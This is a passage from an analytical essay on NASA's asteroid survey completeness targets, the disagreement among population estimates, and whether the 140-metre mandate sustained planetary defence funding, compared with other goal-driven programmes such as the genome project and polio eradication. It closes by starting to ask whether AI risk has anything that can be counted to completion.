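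The 2011 figure of 981 asteroids larger than 1 km has a separate problem. To convert H to diameter, Mainzer's team used the mix of albedos found among asteroids of the same size. Pale asteroids are more common among those with the same H, because they are smaller and small asteroids outnumber large ones. Ignoring this makes asteroids seem larger than they are. *NEOMOD 3* corrects for it and estimates that only 830 ± 60 are larger than 1 km. If that is right, some of the 874 that NASA lists as larger than 1 km are probably smaller.

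### Why recent studies disagree

Harris and Chodas relied on re-detections of known asteroids. For *NEOMOD 2*, David Nesvorný's team instead worked out what one Catalina telescope would miss. They simulated asteroids drifting out of 11 parts of the main belt, added comets, and placed 10,000 test objects in each small range of orbits. They then checked which test objects would have appeared in about 224,000 sets of images from 2013 to 2022. The team estimated how often the software overlooked an asteroid by comparing the known asteroids that should have been visible each night with those it detected. Finally, they adjusted the model's 30 parameters until it matched about 14,000 real detections.

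*The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (Deienno, Denneau and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to 4,646 near-Earth objects detected by the four ATLAS telescopes. ATLAS covers much more of the sky than Catalina, including the far south, but it cannot detect objects as faint as Catalina can. Grav and Mainzer simulated past surveys in monthly steps from 1970.

| Study | Larger than about 1 km | Larger than about 140 m |
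|---|---|---|
| Harris and Chodas | 96% | 55% (H below 22) |
| Grav and Mainzer | 88% | 38% (by diameter) |
| *NEOMOD 2* | 91% | 47–49% (H below 22) |
| Deienno and colleagues | 88% | 36% (H below 22.25) |

Harris and Chodas estimated that there are 940 large asteroids, and *NEOMOD 2* estimated 936. Their completeness figures differ because they used catalogues with different magnitudes and so counted different numbers of known large asteroids. Nesvorný's team acknowledged that the re-detection method may be more accurate for these objects.

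Two of the four estimates are below 90 percent, the level NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed. Grav and Mainzer attribute most of their shortfall to leaving WISE out of their simulation. WISE had discovered at least 55 asteroids larger than 1 km, and adding those would bring their figure to about 94 percent. The estimate by Deienno and colleagues is harder to dismiss because ATLAS is better than Catalina at finding large asteroids in neglected parts of the sky. In the *NEOMOD 2* simulation, about 4 percent of large objects never appeared in any Catalina image. Still, Deienno and colleagues give a range of 86 to 91 percent, so by their estimate astronomers may have met the kilometre goal.

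At 140 m, most of the disagreement is about how many asteroids exist. Grav and Mainzer assumed a population of 25,000 and calculated that surveys had found about 9,750, or 39 percent. If the population were 20,000, as in *NEOMOD 3*, the same number of discoveries would be 49 percent of the total. Their stated error of 0.3 percentage points covers the variation between ten runs of their model but not the uncertainty in the population.

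The 36 percent from Deienno and colleagues is for a slightly fainter cutoff, at which *NEOMOD 2* gives 44 percent and Harris and Chodas's population gives about 50. Deienno and colleagues say that Catalina is better suited to estimating the number of small objects, so their figure deserves less weight here. The other population estimates, combined with the August 2025 count, give a completeness of about 45 to 60 percent.

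Some published figures are also wrong. *NEOMOD 3* cites *NEOMOD 2* for a completeness of 35 percent at H = 22, but the table in *NEOMOD 2* gives that figure for H = 22.75. The text of *NEOMOD 2* gives 26 percent for H = 22.75, but its table gives 26 percent for H = 23.25. Deam and colleagues later used 26 percent as the lower end of their range.

*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*, from November 2026, gives the newest figure, about 40 percent, which covers only asteroids between 140 m and 1 km. By NASA's 2025 numbers, leaving out asteroids larger than 1 km lowers completeness from 45 to 43 percent, so the new figure does not mean that completeness has fallen.

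### Whether the target distorted the measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target, because people may find ways to raise the number that do little for its original purpose. A misleading number is not enough to show that this has happened, since it could have other causes. The pressure on NASA was also fairly weak, because the Survey Act set no penalty for missing its goal.

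At the 140 m threshold, NASA assumes a population of about 25,000. This is higher than the estimates from Harris and Chodas, *NEOMOD 2* and *NEOMOD 3*, so NASA's reported completeness is lower than those estimates would give. The large drop from an earlier estimate of 100,000 did make progress look better, but it came from better survey data, and several teams using different methods have reached similar totals.

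Grav and Mainzer estimate that by the end of 2022 astronomers had found 42 percent of the Amors and 35 percent of the Atens larger than 140 m. Amors remain entirely outside Earth's orbit, while Atens cross it but stay mostly inside it. Both groups count equally toward the goal, although an Amor cannot hit Earth on its present orbit.

This imbalance probably arises because ground-based telescopes mostly search the part of the sky opposite the Sun. If the target were causing it, surveys would also concentrate on objects large enough to count. But the share of discoveries brighter than H = 23 fell from 55 percent in 2011 to 23 percent in 2022, while discoveries of fainter objects rose from 401 to 2,460 a year. NASA is also paying for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that should find the neglected groups. In simulations, it detects about 95 percent of the Atens larger than 140 m in five years,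 but only 57 percent of the Amors.

Planners of new surveys have redefined the population for which they measure completeness. Željko Ivezić and Lynne Jones write in *Science-Driven Optimization of the LSST Observing Strategy* (2017) that "in recent practice" astronomers evaluate completeness for potentially hazardous asteroids with H up to 22. NASA tried to limit the law to this narrower group in 2007 and used the same group for NEO Surveyor's requirement.

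*The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope as a Near-Earth Object Discovery Machine* (2017) explains that hazardous asteroids come closer to Earth than other near-Earth asteroids and so reach a greater peak brightness. A survey can therefore look more complete when only hazardous asteroids are counted. Grav and Mainzer expect that after NEO Surveyor's first five years, astronomers will know 82 percent of the hazardous asteroids larger than 140 m but 76 percent of all near-Earth asteroids of that size. Counting only the hazardous ones is defensible, but NASA's published completeness figure for 2025 still uses the wider population.

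Many discoveries get too few follow-up observations to be useful later. In 2023 Grav and Mainzer found that almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids had less than seven days of observations, which left them "basically lost" even though they still count as found. Only a third had observations from two or more separate periods of good visibility.

Some candidates never reach the catalogue. Vereš, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods*, examined 36,046 candidates posted for confirmation between 2019 and 2024. About 11 percent, or nearly 600 a year, remained unconfirmed because observers did not follow them up sufficiently. Earlier work suggests that most of these were real near-Earth objects. Observers also spend much of their time on false leads, since only about 55 percent of the candidates in 2024 turned out to be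 near-Earth objects. Vereš and colleagues tested software that removed more than 80 percent of the false leads and ultimately lost an estimated 1 percent or so of the real objects.

These gaps are real, but the target probably did not cause them. Small asteroids fade within days or weeks, so they probably account for most of the brief observations, and they do not count toward the 140-metre mandate. A better test would be how well astronomers have tracked the 11,373 objects that do count. NASA could publish the share whose orbits are known precisely enough to find them again.

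The Survey Act also requires NASA to characterize asteroids by measuring their physical properties, but the completeness figure does not include this work. An asteroid counts once it has an orbit and an estimated H, even if nobody knows its size to within a factor of two. Grav and Mainzer expect NEO Surveyor to add infrared measurements for about 7,500 of the already known asteroids larger than 140 m, which would provide diameters and albedos for about ten times as many asteroids of that size as astronomers have now. Characterization has clearly fallen far behind discovery. This is consistent with NASA caring mainly about the count, but the gap would probably exist without a target because visible-light surveys cannot measure diameters directly. The decision to build an infrared telescope, which can both find and measure asteroids, is evidence that the target has not led NASA to ignore the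 problem.

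## Whether the targets sustained the budget, 1998 to 2026

NASA's budget for finding asteroids was about $3 million in 1998. By fiscal 2024 its planetary defence budget was almost $297 million. At least one of the two national goals applied throughout that time, but that does not show that the goals caused the growth. Most of the money came long after Congress passed the 140-metre mandate, and NASA justified several of the increases on other grounds.

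### The yearly figures

The figures for fiscal 2008 to 2020 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Casey Dreier, 2019), which compiled them from budget documents. Most later figures come from the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) and *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). All figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

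| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Received, without DART and NEO Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Not given | About 3 | About 3 |
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
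| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 59.0 |
| 2020 | 150.0 | 160.0 (House proposal) | Not given |
| 2023 | Not given | 135.5 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | About 250 | 296.7 | 41.0 |
| 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 41 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | About 338 | About 38 |

The 2024 request combines $209.7 million for NEO Surveyor with about $40 million for ground-based work. Both figures come from *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a Planetary Society briefing for its volunteer lobbyists. For 2026, Congress gave the telescope $300 million, and that year's total assumes that the rest of the programme received the $38 million NASA requested.

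Spending between 1998 and 2008 is harder to trace. Around the turn of the century, NASA managed all its sciences together and published less detail about planetary spending, according to the Planetary Society's *The Planetary Exploration Budget Dataset*. In fiscal 2004 NASA also began charging overhead to individual projects, which makes projects look roughly 10 percent more expensive from that year on.

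The last column mostly covers the search from the ground. It reached $40 million in 2014 and was still about $41 million in 2025, although prices rose by more than a third in between. Nearly all the budget's growth after 2014 went to two spacecraft.

No comparable total exists for fiscal 2027. NASA left earlier years' spending out of its April 2026 request, so the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) could not compare individual programmes with previous years. A year earlier, NASA had projected $346.3 million for planetary defence in 2027, including $305.5 million for NEO Surveyor. The House Appropriations Committee's bill includes $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026).

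### Asteroids as a destination for astronauts

Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for more spending on asteroid searches. He points out that the arguments for searching were the same in 2019 as in 2005, so they cannot explain why the money arrived when it did.

The Survey Act did not bring substantial funding. It became law at the end of 2005, too late to affect the fiscal 2007 request, which went to Congress about five weeks later. In the next three requests, prepared with the mandate in force, NASA asked for $4.1 million, $3.7 million and $3.8 million. Dreier notes that this was less than employees at NASA headquarters spent on travel.

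NASA first requested a large increase for fiscal 2011, when it asked for $20.8 million. A committee convened by the Obama administration had concluded in 2009 that NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon was unsustainable, and had suggested a near-Earth asteroid as an interim destination. In its request, NASA cancelled the Moon programme and proposed a larger asteroid search, partly to find asteroids that astronauts could visit. It received only $7.8 million that year, but got the full $20.4 million it requested for 2012.

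In its fiscal 2014 request, NASA doubled the search budget and proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* (Foust 2014) links the doubling to this plan. An asteroid small enough to tow to the Moon is far too small to count toward the 140-metre mandate, so this is the clearest case of the search getting money for a purpose other than meeting its target.

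The cause of the 2011 increase is less clear. NASA also cited the National Research Council's 2010 report, which showed what larger budgets could achieve. Dreier accepts that the report helped. He infers motives largely from NASA's written justifications, which show what the agency expected to persuade Congress, not necessarily why the White House agreed. The plans for astronauts probably explain why the money came in 2010 rather than 2007. But the mandate had given the council a specific survey to assess, so NASA already had a use for the money.

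Funding for the search also outlasted those plans. The Trump administration ended the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017, and funding dipped to $35 million in 2018 before rising to $59 million in 2019. If the search had depended entirely on the mission, its funding should have fallen back to around $20 million.

### Chelyabinsk and the budget calendar

Dreier considers it unlikely that the Chelyabinsk explosion of 15 February 2013 caused the doubling in fiscal 2014, because the White House had already settled the request.

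The usual budget calendar supports him, but the budget was late in 2013. Agencies send proposals to the White House budget office in September, and the office returns its decisions around the end of November. The President is supposed to send the budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, which in 2013 was 11 days before the explosion. The administration did not publish it until 10 April, so it had almost eight weeks after the explosion in which it could have added money for asteroids.

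A last-minute addition is still improbable, because the increase was part of the plan for the redirect mission, and engineers had published a detailed proposal in 2012 for capturing a small asteroid. The fiscal 2015 request is better evidence, because NASA prepared it entirely after Chelyabinsk and asked for $40 million, slightly less than the year before. Congress did not add money for the search to the fiscal 2013 budget either, although it completed that budget in March 2013, only weeks after the explosion.

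Chelyabinsk may have made it easier for Congress to approve the doubling in January 2014. But Congress had also given NASA everything it requested for the search in 2012, when there had been no recent impact.

### DART and its laboratory

Congress gave planetary defence $10 million more than NASA had requested in fiscal 2017 and $26 million more in fiscal 2018. Much of the budget in those years went to DART, the asteroid deflection test, which NASA did not formally propose until its fiscal 2019 request.

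Dreier says the sudden interest was likely due to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART. The laboratory was finishing a probe to the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow it. This explanation is plausible because members of Congress often try to protect employers in their states, but Dreier's evidence is circumstantial.

DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million budget in 2019. It was not designed to find asteroids, so more than 60 percent of that year's budget did not contribute to the 140-metre count. In 2018, when DART's funding grew from $16.1 million to $41 million, funding for the search fell by about a fifth.

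DART helped the search indirectly. NASA had created a budget line for planetary defence missions, and in 2019 it expected DART's costs to fall to $9.1 million by 2022. When NASA approved the infrared telescope that September, the budget line was already in place and would soon have some money to spare.

### Raising a budget

A target might help raise a budget, keep it above a minimum, or restore money after a cut. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a programme can have steady funding for years without getting enough to finish its work.

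NASA doubled its search budget to $3 million in 1998, a small increase that came with the kilometre goal. But it announced both under pressure from the same subcommittee, and it might have found the extra $1.5 million without committing to a percentage.

As Dreier argues, the 140-metre mandate had no visible effect on the budget for years. But he wrote in 2019, before NASA had spent much on the NEO Surveyor telescope. At the time, NASA projected a planetary defence budget of $100 million for fiscal 2024, which did not yet include the telescope. The programme actually received $296.7 million that year, $255.7 million of it for NEO Surveyor. The largest increase in the series therefore paid for a telescope that NASA designed to meet the mandate.

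NASA would probably not have built this telescope without the mandate. Science panels had not selected it, and the National Academies supported it in 2019 as a way to meet the Survey Act's goal. But the mandate was not enough on its own, since NASA took almost 14 years to commit to the telescope. It mainly influenced what NASA bought once the agency had a planetary defence programme that could pay for spacecraft.

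### Keeping a floor under it

Funding for the search continued through every administration from Clinton's to Trump's second. No known total since 1998 is below the $3 million minimum that Pilcher promised, but the $3.3 million of 2008 was worth only about $2.5 million in 1998 prices.

In 2008 the asteroid search received about 0.02 percent of NASA's budget. A budget this small may survive because cutting it would save so little. The minimum level of funding was also much too low to meet the 140-metre mandate.

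The administration's request for fiscal 2026 is a harder test, because it proposed to cut NASA's science budget almost in half. NASA gives the 2024 budget and the 2026 request for each programme, in millions of dollars:

| Programme | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA science | 7,325.4 | 3,907.6 | −47% |
| NEO Surveyor | 255.7 | 266.3 | +4% |
| Other planetary defence | 41.0 | 38.0 | −7% |
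| Planetary research and analysis | 219.1 | 158.2 | −28% |
| Space weather | 40.5 | 54.9 | +36% |
| Dragonfly | 360.0 | 494.1 | +37% |
| Roman Space Telescope | 407.3 | 156.6 | −62% |

NEO Surveyor's increase is weak evidence that the mandate sustained funding, because Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, did better without any legal target. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) groups both missions with the Roman telescope as projects near launch that the administration chose to keep funding in its next budget, even as it again proposed cutting science by almost half. An administration has a good reason to finish a spacecraft that NASA has mostly paid for.

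The administration proposed to cut the rest of planetary defence by only 7 percent, compared with 28 percent for general planetary research, even though the ground-based search has no launch date to protect it. This fits the idea that a target protects a budget. But the administration also wanted to raise the budget of NASA's space weather programme by more than a third, and that programme, which studies how solar storms and other changes in conditions in space affect technology and people, has no catalogue to complete.

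The two programmes share a practical purpose. The NASA Office of Inspector General classes both as applied science, meaning work that mainly serves the public. It also cites a survey in which six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA. Public safety therefore explains the funding floor at least as well as the numerical target does.

The funding floor is far below the current budget. In its fiscal 2026 request, NASA projected that planetary defence would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, once it had finished building NEO Surveyor. Of the $81 million, $37.1 million would go to the telescope and $44 million to everything else. Astronomers will still be far from finding 90 percent of the asteroids covered by the mandate in 2028, but the unfinished mandate has not led NASA to plan another large mission. It may help NASA get funding to run the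 telescopes it already has.

### Restoring money after a cut

The best evidence that the mandate helped to restore money comes from NEO Surveyor. After NASA proposed in 2022 to delay the telescope, Congress restored a little over a third of the fiscal 2023 cut. The project recovered more in 2024, when it received $255.7 million instead of the $75 million NASA had planned at the time of the cut. This was $71.7 million more than in the plan from before the cut, enough to make up 85 percent of the previous year's shortfall, although the telescope had become more expensive by then.

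The mandate was part of the case for this money, as in 2022. The Planetary Society told its volunteers that NASA had missed the 2020 goal for lack of funding, that the telescope should reach 90 percent within ten years of launch, and that anything less than $209.7 million in fiscal 2024 would delay the telescope. By then NASA had also committed to a cost and a launch date, which would have made a second cut harder to justify.

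Fiscal 2026 is much weaker evidence, because the administration had not asked to cut the telescope. The House first proposed the same $266.3 million as the administration, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2025). Congress then provided $33.7 million more than that, in a law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science 2025*. But in the same law Congress rejected almost all the science cuts, including those to missions that had no numerical targets. Kiraly reports that it provided $63 million for the Chandra X-ray telescope, which the administration had wanted to cancel, and gave the Roman telescope nearly twice the requested amount.

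Members of Congress could also defend the asteroid search without citing the target. At the May 2025 hearing, Republican chairmen quoted the completeness figure, but Democrats who objected to the proposed cuts used other arguments, as Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports. Valerie Foushee said the cuts threatened national security and American leadership, and George Whitesides asked whether the "catastrophic risk" justified spending more on asteroids.

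### What a better test would need

The evidence all comes from one programme in one agency. The programme's budget rose sharply only a few times, and NASA proposed one severe cut to the telescope. Each of these decisions has at least two reasonable explanations, and nobody can observe what Congress would have spent on asteroids without the targets.

The targets and the funding may also have a common cause. Congress passed the mandate because some of its members already cared about asteroids, and those members would probably have defended the search even without it. A simple comparison of programmes with and without targets would then overstate the targets' effect.

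A better study would compare programmes of similar size, some with countable goals and some without, starting several years before anyone set the goals. It would concentrate on years when the whole agency faced cuts, since almost any programme can keep its funding when budgets are growing. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a floor, for example a smaller percentage cut than the agency's as a whole. They would also need to separate running costs from spacecraft costs, because a single mission can triple a small programme's budget and then drop out of it.

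For NASA, the most useful missing evidence is what the agency asked the White House for each autumn and how the budget office replied, because the published requests show only the result. If NASA's managers asked for a full survey every year from 2006 and the budget office refused, the mandate changed the agency's priorities but not its budget. If they never asked, the mandate did not change the agency's priorities either.

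## Other public programmes with goals that can be completed

The table compares five other public efforts with stated goals, which are a useful check on the asteroid record. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US agency for medical research.

| Programme | Goal | Due | Result | Funding at or after the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Sequence 95% of the gene-containing part of human DNA | 2005 | Met in April 2003 | Level for several years |
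| Smallpox eradication | No cases anywhere | 1976 | Last natural case in October 1977 | Campaign and routine vaccination ended |
| Polio eradication | No cases anywhere | 2000 | Unfinished | Cut by 30% for 2026 |
| NIH doubling | Twice the 1998 budget | 2003 | Met | Down 22% by 2015, after inflation |
| War on cancer | The "conquest of cancer" | None | Open | Roughly doubled from 1972 to 2021, after inflation |

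These cases overlap. NIH was involved in three of them, and its budget doubled during the last five years of the genome project.

### The Human Genome Project

In 1990 NIH and the Department of Energy began a 15-year project to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The Scientist's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* reported that the first Bush administration wanted to raise the project's funding from $53 million to $128 million, and that Congress seemed willing, at a time when the space station and a giant particle accelerator were controversial. Supporters could tell Congress what the project would produce and that it would cost about $3 billion.

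According to the Department of Energy's *Budget*, human sequencing was only a small part of that price, which also covered work on other organisms, new technology and ethics. The yearly figures for 1990 to 2003 add up to $3.7 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

The Human Genome Project's managers set intermediate goals that outsiders could check. For example, they wanted a map of the genome with 600 to 1,500 markers, and had one with 3,000 by September 1994. According to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, they revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because work was going faster than expected, and the project finished a rough draft of the sequence in June 2000, a year early.

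The Human Genome Project's final goal covered only the gene-containing part of the genome, and the project finished 99 percent of that part, according to the Department of Energy. The goal left out the hardest part, the long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not sequence. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk et al., 2022) filled in the missing part, about 8 percent of the genome, almost two decades later.

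Leaders of the Human Genome Project planned what came next before the project ended. In *What's Next?*, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that led the project, describes a follow-up map of human genetic variation that began in October 2002. NHGRI says it also published a broad plan for genomics in April 2003, after almost two years of discussions with hundreds of scientists.

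NHGRI's funding did not drop suddenly when the Human Genome Project was completed in 2003. The institute's *Funding History* lists $465.0 million for 2003 and $490.5 million for 2004, a rise of 5.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for NIH as a whole. Its 2007 budget of $486.4 million was about 11 percent below the 2003 level after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research. NIH as a whole lost 8 percent over the same period, so most of the institute's decline came from the NIH-wide freeze.

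In the long run the institute's budget did shrink, and its $663.2 million for 2026 is worth about 27 percent less than its 2003 budget, while NIH's total is worth 10 percent less. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed merging the institute into another, but Congress kept it separate. The Department of Energy cut its funding sooner, from $90.1 million in 2002 to $64.2 million in the project's final year. By then NIH had a permanent genetics institute, with staff and researchers who needed new work, and this probably did more to sustain funding than the project's success.

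### Smallpox and polio

In 1959, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to eradicate smallpox but provided little money, much as Congress later did with the Survey Act. In 1967 WHO began a properly funded campaign with a ten-year deadline, which it missed by only ten months. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) puts the cost from 1967 at about $300 million, a third of it from international sources. After eradication, countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox, and the end of this spending was one of the main benefits of finishing the campaign.

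In 1988 WHO's members set out to do the same for polio by 2000. The disease was then paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly children. By 2025 wild poliovirus cases had fallen to 52, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan (Herriman, 2026, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*). Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s (Herriman, 2026, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*).

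The last polio cases have proved very hard to prevent. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases worldwide in 2026 as of 24 October. Pakistan's count had fallen to six, but Afghanistan had 42, twice as many as in all of 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

The cost of eradicating polio has not fallen with the number of cases. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and the Gates Foundation, first asked for $4.8 billion for 2022 to 2026. It later moved its deadlines to 2027 for the wild virus and 2029 for strains descended from the oral vaccine, and raised the request to $6.9 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*. That averages about $860 million a year,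 or $17 million for each wild case in 2025. The money also goes toward fighting vaccine-derived outbreaks and keeping the virus out of countries that have eliminated it, so $17 million is not the cost of preventing one case. But the partnership vaccinated 440 million children in 2025, and little of its spending depends on how many people still fall ill.

Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox was because most infections go unnoticed. Smallpox gave almost everyone who caught it an obvious rash, so health workers could find the patients and vaccinate the people around them. Polio paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, so the virus can spread widely before anyone detects it.

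Donors kept funding the polio programme for another 25 years after it missed its 2000 deadline, and Britain alone has given more than $1.75 billion. The large cuts came when the United States and other rich countries reduced foreign aid generally. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) put the shortfall at $1.7 billion up to 2029. Britain later announced that it would stop funding the initiative too, and GPEI warned that a resurgence would cost far more than completing eradication. That is a strong argument, but donors cut the budget even though the programme was more than 99.9 percent of the way to its goal.

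### Doubling the NIH budget

Congress and two presidents doubled the NIH budget from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) says that a bipartisan group in Congress wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. A doubling was easy to campaign for, and *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2024) describes how advocates tested their messages in opinion polls and placed them in newspapers across the country.

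The target did not mention results, so once Congress had met it, supporters had no unfinished task to point to. The budget grew by 3.2 percent in 2004 and 2.0 percent in 2005, and shrank slightly in 2006. By 2015 its purchasing power was 22.4 percent below the 2003 peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Congress raised the budget faster than inflation from 2016 to 2023, but its purchasing power in 2026 was still 10.3 percent below the peak.

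Freeman and Van Reenen use a simple model to explain why a rapid increase does damage even if nobody reverses it. If K is the number of working scientists, I the number who enter each year and δ the share who leave, then

K(this year) = I + (1 − δ) × K(last year)

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five equal annual steps, it must recruit 250 in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, so nearly two-thirds of the entry-level jobs disappear even though the budget has not fallen. If the field grows over 20 years instead, recruitment peaks at about 148 a year and the drop is much smaller.

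Laboratories hired many more junior researchers while the NIH budget doubled, and afterwards more scientists competed for fewer grants. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell from 35.1 to 23.6 percent for applicants who had held NIH grants before, and from 20.5 to 14.7 percent for first-time applicants.

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what researchers would have produced without it. They recommend choosing a target ratio of research spending to national income and moving toward it gradually. Sampat also prefers gradual growth, combined with experiments on how best to spend the money.

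### The war on cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, had lobbied hard for it. Nixon said Congress was committed to providing "whatever is necessary" to conquer cancer, but the law set no measure of success and no completion date.

Some supporters set their own date for a cure. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (2021) quotes the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler as saying that some people expected one as early as 1976. By about 1978, critics were calling the effort a "medical Vietnam".

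Despite the disappointment, annual federal spending on cancer research rose from $500 million in 1972 to $6.5 billion in 2021, according to *The 50 years' war* (Brawley and Goldberg, 2021). Prices rose about sixfold over the same period, so real spending roughly doubled. Because the goal was open-ended, any advance in prevention, diagnosis or treatment could count as a success.

The 1971 law gave cancer research a special procedure, described in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, by which the institute's director sends a budget proposal straight to the president. Other fields did less well at first. In 1974 the President's Cancer Panel, which the same law created, was already worried that the budgets of the other NIH institutes were stagnating.

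The administration's 2026 request would have cut the NIH budget by 40.6 percent, but Congress raised it by 1.0 percent and raised the National Cancer Institute's by 1.8 percent. As with NASA's science budget that year, Congress protected programmes that had no defined end point.

### Research on goals and targets

Psychologists have good evidence that specific goals improve people's work. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) reviewed 35 years of research on more than 40,000 people and over 100 tasks. People with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. In one field study, Latham and Baldes (1975) asked the drivers of 36 logging trucks to load them to 94 percent of the legal weight. Loads rose from about 60 percent to about 90 percent without extra pay, although the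 study had no control group.

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that goals can narrow people's attention and encourage them to cheat. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes. But the risk is real in public services, where managers are often judged by figures they produce themselves. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspiciously large number of response times just under the limit.

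Targets in English hospitals also brought real improvements. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England, which punished managers for long waits after 2001, with Scotland, which did not. The share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland, although the size of the effect depended on the data used. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) estimated that a four-hour limit in emergency departments shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 percent, although doctors also admitted more patients to hospital to meet the limit.

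This research measures how people perform when they already have most of what they need. It does not test whether a target sustains a budget. The truck drivers had the vehicles they needed, and the English hospitals had rapidly growing budgets and managers who could lose their jobs. When NASA received the 140-metre mandate, it had no suitable telescope, no new money and no penalty for failing. Locke and Latham list ability and commitment among the conditions for a goal to work.

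### What the asteroid surveys have in common with these programmes

Like the genome project, the asteroid surveys have a goal that leaves out the hardest part of the work. In Harris's exponential model, going from 90 to 99 percent completeness takes as long as reaching 90 percent. Polio campaigners, by contrast, cannot stop at 90 percent, because the virus would spread again.

Progress in finding asteroids is also much harder to lose than progress against polio. After a funding cut, polio can return to places that were free of it, while most of a well-tracked asteroid catalogue stays useful. This makes the asteroid goal easier to reach but weakens the case against a cut, because NASA can mostly warn only of delay, while the polio partnership can warn donors that they will lose gains they have already paid for.

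The surveys avoided a gap after the kilometre goal because Congress had already set the next goal, just as the genome institute had a new plan ready when it finished. NEO Surveyor is more like the NIH doubling, with a few years of high spending followed by a planned drop in 2028. NASA has not yet published a plan for what comes afterwards, and the engineers who built the telescope may then face the same problem as the young biologists of 2004.

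None of these programmes ended because it missed a deadline. Polio eradication lost money mainly because of wider cuts to foreign aid, cancer research kept growing after the hopes for 1976 had failed, and NASA got most of its asteroid money after it was clear that the agency would miss its 2020 deadline. The people running a late programme with a clear goal can ask for more time, but these cases do not show that funders pay because of the goal itself.

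The biggest difference is how many people benefit directly from the spending. NIH grants support more than 300,000 researchers at over 2,500 US institutions, many of whom have reason to lobby for the budget whether or not there is a target. NASA's asteroid programme had 64 awards in fiscal 2013. Because it has so few recipients to defend it, the programme depends more on arguments that outsiders can repeat, and the completeness figure is one of the simplest.

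## Whether AI risk has anything to count to completion

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets." Whether AI safety can copy the asteroid surveys' method depends on what made asteroids countable.

Four facts about asteroids let astronomers count toward an end point. The population barely changes within a human lifetime. Observing an asteroid doesn't change its orbit or the light it reflects. Its size gives a rough idea of the damage it would do. Once astronomers know its orbit well, they can usually rule out an impact for the next hundred years, so work done in 1999 is still useful today. AI models differ from asteroids on all four points.

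### New models and new failures

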